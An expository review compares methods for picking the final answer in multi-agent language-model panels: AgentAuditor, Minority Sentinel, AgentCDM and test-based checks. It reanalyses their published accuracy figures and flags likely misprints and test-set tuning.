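Here x is the material from the fork, π(y|x) is the probability that the auditor gives response y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before training. E is the average over all pairs, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a number between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the probabilities. The loss falls as training makes the auditor more likely to choose the right branch and less likely to choose the popular wrong one.

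Suppose the auditor at first gives the correct branch a probability of 30% and the majority's branch 70%. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the ratios become 2 and 0.57, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.25.

This is the same formula as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse responses, and only the choice of examples is new. That choice carries a risk, because if the minority is right in every example and the auditor can see the counts, it could get a low loss by always choosing the smaller branch. A later version of the paper describes a broader training set that includes any fork where one branch reached the right answer, balances the examples to discourage following the majority, and shuffles the branches. Compared with standard DPO training,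 the new method raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points on GSM8K and on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

### AgentAuditor's results

Yang and colleagues used AgentAuditor to replace only the final selection step in five existing multi-agent systems, usually with three agents. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five systems, which apparently all ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

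| | Majority vote | Judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.8% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| AMC | 18.3% | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| MATH | 55.5% | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| MMLU | 68.6% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 56.5% | 57.9% | 59.8% |

The average gain is 3.2 points over the majority vote and 1.9 over the judge, but it shrinks as the agents improve. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor gained 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest model tested, majority votes already scored 92% to 94%, and AgentAuditor gained only about 0.5 to 0.7 points, or six to nine of the 1,319 test questions. Current models are far stronger, so a team would need harder questions to see much benefit.

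Yang and colleagues also scored questions separately by whether the majority was right. Their "solver" reads the candidates and works out the problem again.

| | Judge | Solver | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: right majorities kept | 89.60% | 76.87% | 97.28% |
| GSM8K: minority-correct cases recovered | 6.70% | 34.65% | 65.35% |
| AMC: right majorities kept | 83.33% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
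| AMC: minority-correct cases recovered | 72.73% | 3.64% | 81.82% |

The 6.70% reported for the judge on GSM8K, against 65.35% for AgentAuditor, is probably a misprint for 56.70%. The accompanying text puts AgentAuditor roughly nine points ahead of the judge on both datasets, which matches 56.70%. With that correction, all three GSM8K figures correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 127, with 83 recovered by AgentAuditor, 72 by the judge and 44 by the solver. No whole number of cases out of 127 gives 6.70%. The judge also beat the majority vote on GSM8K in all five systems, which would be unlikely if it had recovered so few correct minority answers and lost a tenth of the correct majority answers. AgentAuditor's advantage over the judge on GSM8K was therefore probably about 11 cases in 127.

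The AMC percentages fit even smaller numbers of cases. The three figures for right majorities correspond to 10, 9 and 11 out of 12. For minority-correct cases, the judge's figure corresponds to 8 out of 11 and AgentAuditor's to 9 out of 11, a difference of one problem. The solver's 3.64% can't come from a single run of 11 cases, since one success would be 9.09%. It could be 2 out of 55, from five runs of the same 11, or a misplaced decimal point in 36.4%, which is 4 out of 11. These AMC figures are too uncertain to rank the methods.

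The overall AMC scores also have a problem. Every score for the vote corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 249, which is what three runs of 83 problems would give. None of the scores for the judge or AgentAuditor does, so they may come from different runs than the vote's.

AgentAuditor used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge and 2,046 for the solver, because the auditor reads only a few steps around each fork. The saving depends on how the system splits the reasoning into steps. In the method section, a language model does the splitting. It would have to read and rewrite every candidate, which would probably use more tokens than the auditor saves. In a later experiment, a language model is an alternative to some simpler splitter. Swapping the two made little difference to accuracy, so the simpler one is the better choice.

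### What the tree adds without training

In these comparisons AgentAuditor had special training and the judge apparently had none, so they don't show what the tree itself contributes. The later version of the paper adds a better test. Three agents answered 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and 3,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Every method chose from the same candidates, and one version of AgentAuditor had only a prompt. The published percentages imply these counts:

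| | MuSiQue: correct and wrong flips | Net gain, in points | TriviaQA: correct and wrong flips | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 147 and 131 | 0.7 | 152 and 192 | −1.3 |
| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 124 and 63 | 2.5 | 105 and 73 | 1.1 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 186 and 80 | 4.4 | 137 and 32 | 3.5 |

The prompt-only version recovered fewer right answers than the judge on both sets. It did better overall because it overturned far fewer right majorities. Training then increased the number of right answers recovered on both sets, and on TriviaQA it more than halved the number of right majorities overturned. This is better evidence for AgentAuditor than the mathematics results, since the test is larger and the candidates are identical.

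Yang and colleagues report an "override precision" of 25.8% on MuSiQue and 38.8% on TriviaQA for the trained version. This measure counts changes from one wrong answer to another as failures. Flip precision, which excludes those changes, is much higher, at 70% and 81%.

Shuffling the branches changed 11.9% of the trained auditor's decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA. Accuracy stayed nearly the same because the changes cancelled out, but the decision on an individual question can depend on the branches' order. A team could run the auditor with the branches in two different orders and keep the majority's answer unless the auditor rejects it both times.

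### Minority Sentinel: judging the debate by its record

Minority Sentinel, the system that He and colleagues built, also starts from the agents' arguments, but a small statistical classifier makes the final decision. Its three agents run on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their prompts make them a strict auditor, a balanced analyst and an intuitive challenger. They answer alone, debate for two rounds and vote. If the vote splits two to one, the system calculates 22 features of the debate:

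- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, how often each side brought new arguments, and how much agreement each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many agents changed their answers.
- Eight describe the quality of the reasoning. GPT-4o supplies seven of them, including a score from 1 to 5 for each side, without seeing the answer key. The eighth is the difference between the two scores.

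Two of the four vote features can't help, because in a two-to-one split the margin is always one vote and the number of different final answers is always two. Removing all four made no meaningful difference.

The classifier, LightGBM, adds up the results of many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The system switches to the minority answer only if this probability exceeds a cut-off, which He and colleagues set separately for each dataset. They required each cut-off to preserve at least 95% of correct majority answers.

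| Dataset | Split votes | Minority right | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-STEM | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 | 1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| WinoGrande | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All | 686 | 175 | 39 | 9 | 1.7 |

Across all 1,754 questions, the system made 39 correct flips and 9 wrong ones (81% correct) and recovered 22% of the outvoted right answers. A GPT-4o judge that read the same debates made 70 correct flips and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

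### How well Minority Sentinel's result holds up

The 1.71-point gain from tuned cut-offs is probably inflated, and the 1.08-point gain from one common cut-off may be too, because He and colleagues chose all the cut-offs using the test questions.

The positive result on all six datasets is limited evidence for the method, because the search can always pick a cut-off so high that the system flips almost no answers, which makes a loss very unlikely. On WinoGrande, the chosen cut-off was 0.94 and the system made one flip, which was right. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds and found gains between 1.31 and 2.00 points. But every repeat used the same 686 debates and chose new cut-offs on them, so the repeats show that the training is stable but don't show whether the gain would carry over to new questions.

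The questions may also be unusual. The vote scored only 70.8% on the 137 GSM8K questions, while votes among copies of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored above 92% on that benchmark in AgentAuditor's tests. Either the sample is exceptionally hard or something in the debates or scoring lowered the agents' measured accuracy. GSM8K supplied 11 of the 39 correct flips, so this matters for the overall result.

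The case against the GPT-4o judge is also weaker than it looks. He and colleagues appear to count a flip as wrong even when neither side was right and the flip didn't reduce accuracy, because the 511 wrong flips they report for always siding with the minority cover every split in which the minority wasn't right. No agent was right on about 275 of the 1,754 questions, but they don't report how many of these questions produced a split. If only 24 of the judge's 94 wrong flips were on such questions, it would have corrected as many answers as it spoiled. Even if all 94 were harmful, a difference at least as large as that between 70 right flips and 94 wrong ones would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The classifier's nine wrong flips seem to be real losses, because the researchers reviewed them and describe the majority's answer as matching the key.

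He and colleagues attribute the judge's result to blind spots it shares with the agents, and argue that a classifier avoids them because it isn't a language model. A simpler explanation is that the judge overturned too many votes. Its prompt told it to ignore the vote count, and it had no rule for keeping the majority answer in close cases. When the researchers instead overturned the majority only if there was a large gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two sides, they got seven correct flips and three wrong ones. With this cut-off, GPT-4o did slightly better than the majority vote, although it had done worse than the vote as an unrestricted judge. A fair comparison would give the judge a confidence threshold too, set on the same labelled questions.

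The classifier works without GPT-4o's scores. Using the other 14 features, again with tuned cut-offs, it made 32 correct flips and 7 wrong ones, a net gain of 1.43 points.

### Choosing between an auditor and a classifier

| | AgentAuditor | Minority Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | None for the prompt-only version; many splits with known answers for training | Several hundred splits with known answers, plus more to set the cut-off |
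| Extra cost | Building the tree and about 1,000 tokens per question | One GPT-4o call per split, or none without the quality scores |
| Who decides | A language model | A small classifier |
| Panel | Any panel that writes out its reasoning | Three agents that debate for two rounds |

Of the two methods, a team without labels can use only the prompt-only auditor, though it still needs a labelled sample to find out whether the auditor helps. The classifier takes less computation if the system already runs debates, but otherwise it needs nine responses per question. It also learns patterns specific to particular agents. In six of its nine wrong flips, the minority was the GPT-4o-mini agent, which had been prompted to resist the group, so its persistence was weak evidence that it was right. A team that changes a model or a role prompt should retrain the classifier.

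The published gains of AgentAuditor and Minority Sentinel don't show which method is better, because the agents, questions and amount of training differ. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor recovered 65% of the outvoted correct answers and Minority Sentinel recovered a similar 69%, but the second figure is based on only 16 answers, of which it recovered 11. Neither paper compares its method with a rule that combines a judge's ranking with the vote, like those in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, although such a rule requires no tree or debate.

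### Looking for evidence against each answer

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCDM*, borrow a procedure from intelligence analysis called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts tend to gather support for the explanation they already favour. The procedure has them list all the explanations, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the circle puzzle, the table might look like this:

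| Evidence | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The large circumference is three times the small one | consistent | consistent |
| The centre's path is four small circumferences long | inconsistent | consistent |
| A coin rolled around an equal coin turns twice, not once | inconsistent with the reasoning for 3 | consistent |

The fact that persuaded three agents doesn't distinguish between the answers, and the table has no row for how many agents gave each one. The judge reviews the table for bias and tries to refute its own conclusion before reporting it. But the judge writes the evidence itself, so if it misses the coins or the centre's path, the table will only make the wrong answer look more rigorous.

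Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this in two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, they rewarded it for answering correctly, using the right format and following the procedure. In the second, they gradually replaced the detailed instructions with a short version and rewarded reasoning that only had to resemble the procedure. Over three sets of exam questions, the trained judge averaged 77.5%, compared with about 66% for several voting methods.

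The results on MMLU-Pro suggest that much of this gain has little to do with weighing the agents' answers:

| Model behind the agents | One agent | Ordinary judge | AgentCDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 31.7% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 47.4% | 48.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 49.2% | 51.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

The agents' accuracy varies by 36 points, but AgentCDM's varies by only nine. Its judge was trained on questions from the same benchmark and is probably answering many of the test questions itself. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the judge scores without seeing the candidate answers. It did no better than an ordinary judge when the agents were GPT-4, the case in which it has the least to add.

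A cleaner test of the procedure keeps the model fixed and changes only the judge's prompt. In this test, the structured prompt beat an ordinary judge by about two points on average, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 71.2% to 64.2%. The two training stages helped on MMLU-Pro only when combined. The first alone scored 49.4% and the second alone 52.1%, compared with 52.5% for a plain prompt and 65.2% for both stages together.

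*The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a still smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to read several solutions and write a final one. On four benchmarks, the trained model scored three to seven points higher than both voting and the same model without the training. So training a judge can help without any special format for its reasoning, though a judge that writes its own solution may be solving the problem itself instead of selecting an answer.

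### When an outside check is enough

All these methods assess whether an argument looks right. For some questions, a program can test the answer itself by running code, substituting a number back into an equation, or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. If such a test is reliable and takes little compute, a system should apply it to every candidate answer and report one that passes, without using a tree, a classifier or a judge.

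In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) measured the difference on 3,241 programs written by language models. Seven judges voted on whether each program was correct. Shu separately ran each program on about a fifth of the full test suite that defined correctness.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven judges | 82.44% |
| Seven judges, with the tests deciding four-to-three splits | 85.62% |
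| The tests alone | 87.60% |

The judges made the tests less useful because, in the middle row, the test result replaces one vote on the majority side, which can change the outcome only when the margin is a single vote. Such votes made up 16.2% of the cases, but 370 of the judges' 569 errors were on programs where the vote wasn't close. Restricting a check to close votes makes sense only if the check is expensive, as when a human expert has to do it.

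One program in the study counted the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1, using the correct formula 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for n above 1. The panel rejected it by four votes to three, and one judge supported the rejection with a faulty derivation. The program passed the tests, which did not assess anyone's derivation.

The tests had an advantage in this study because they came from the suite that defined the right answer. They could never reject a correct program, and their only errors were passing faulty ones. Tests that a language model writes can also reject correct programs, and may repeat the misreading of the task that caused the bug.

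If a check can only rule answers out, the system can discard the candidates that fail it and use a vote or an auditor to choose among the rest. In the circle puzzle, rolling one coin around another of the same size rules out the method of dividing circumferences, because the method predicts one turn and the coin makes two. This removes the argument that gave 3 its majority, though it doesn't prove that the answer is 4.
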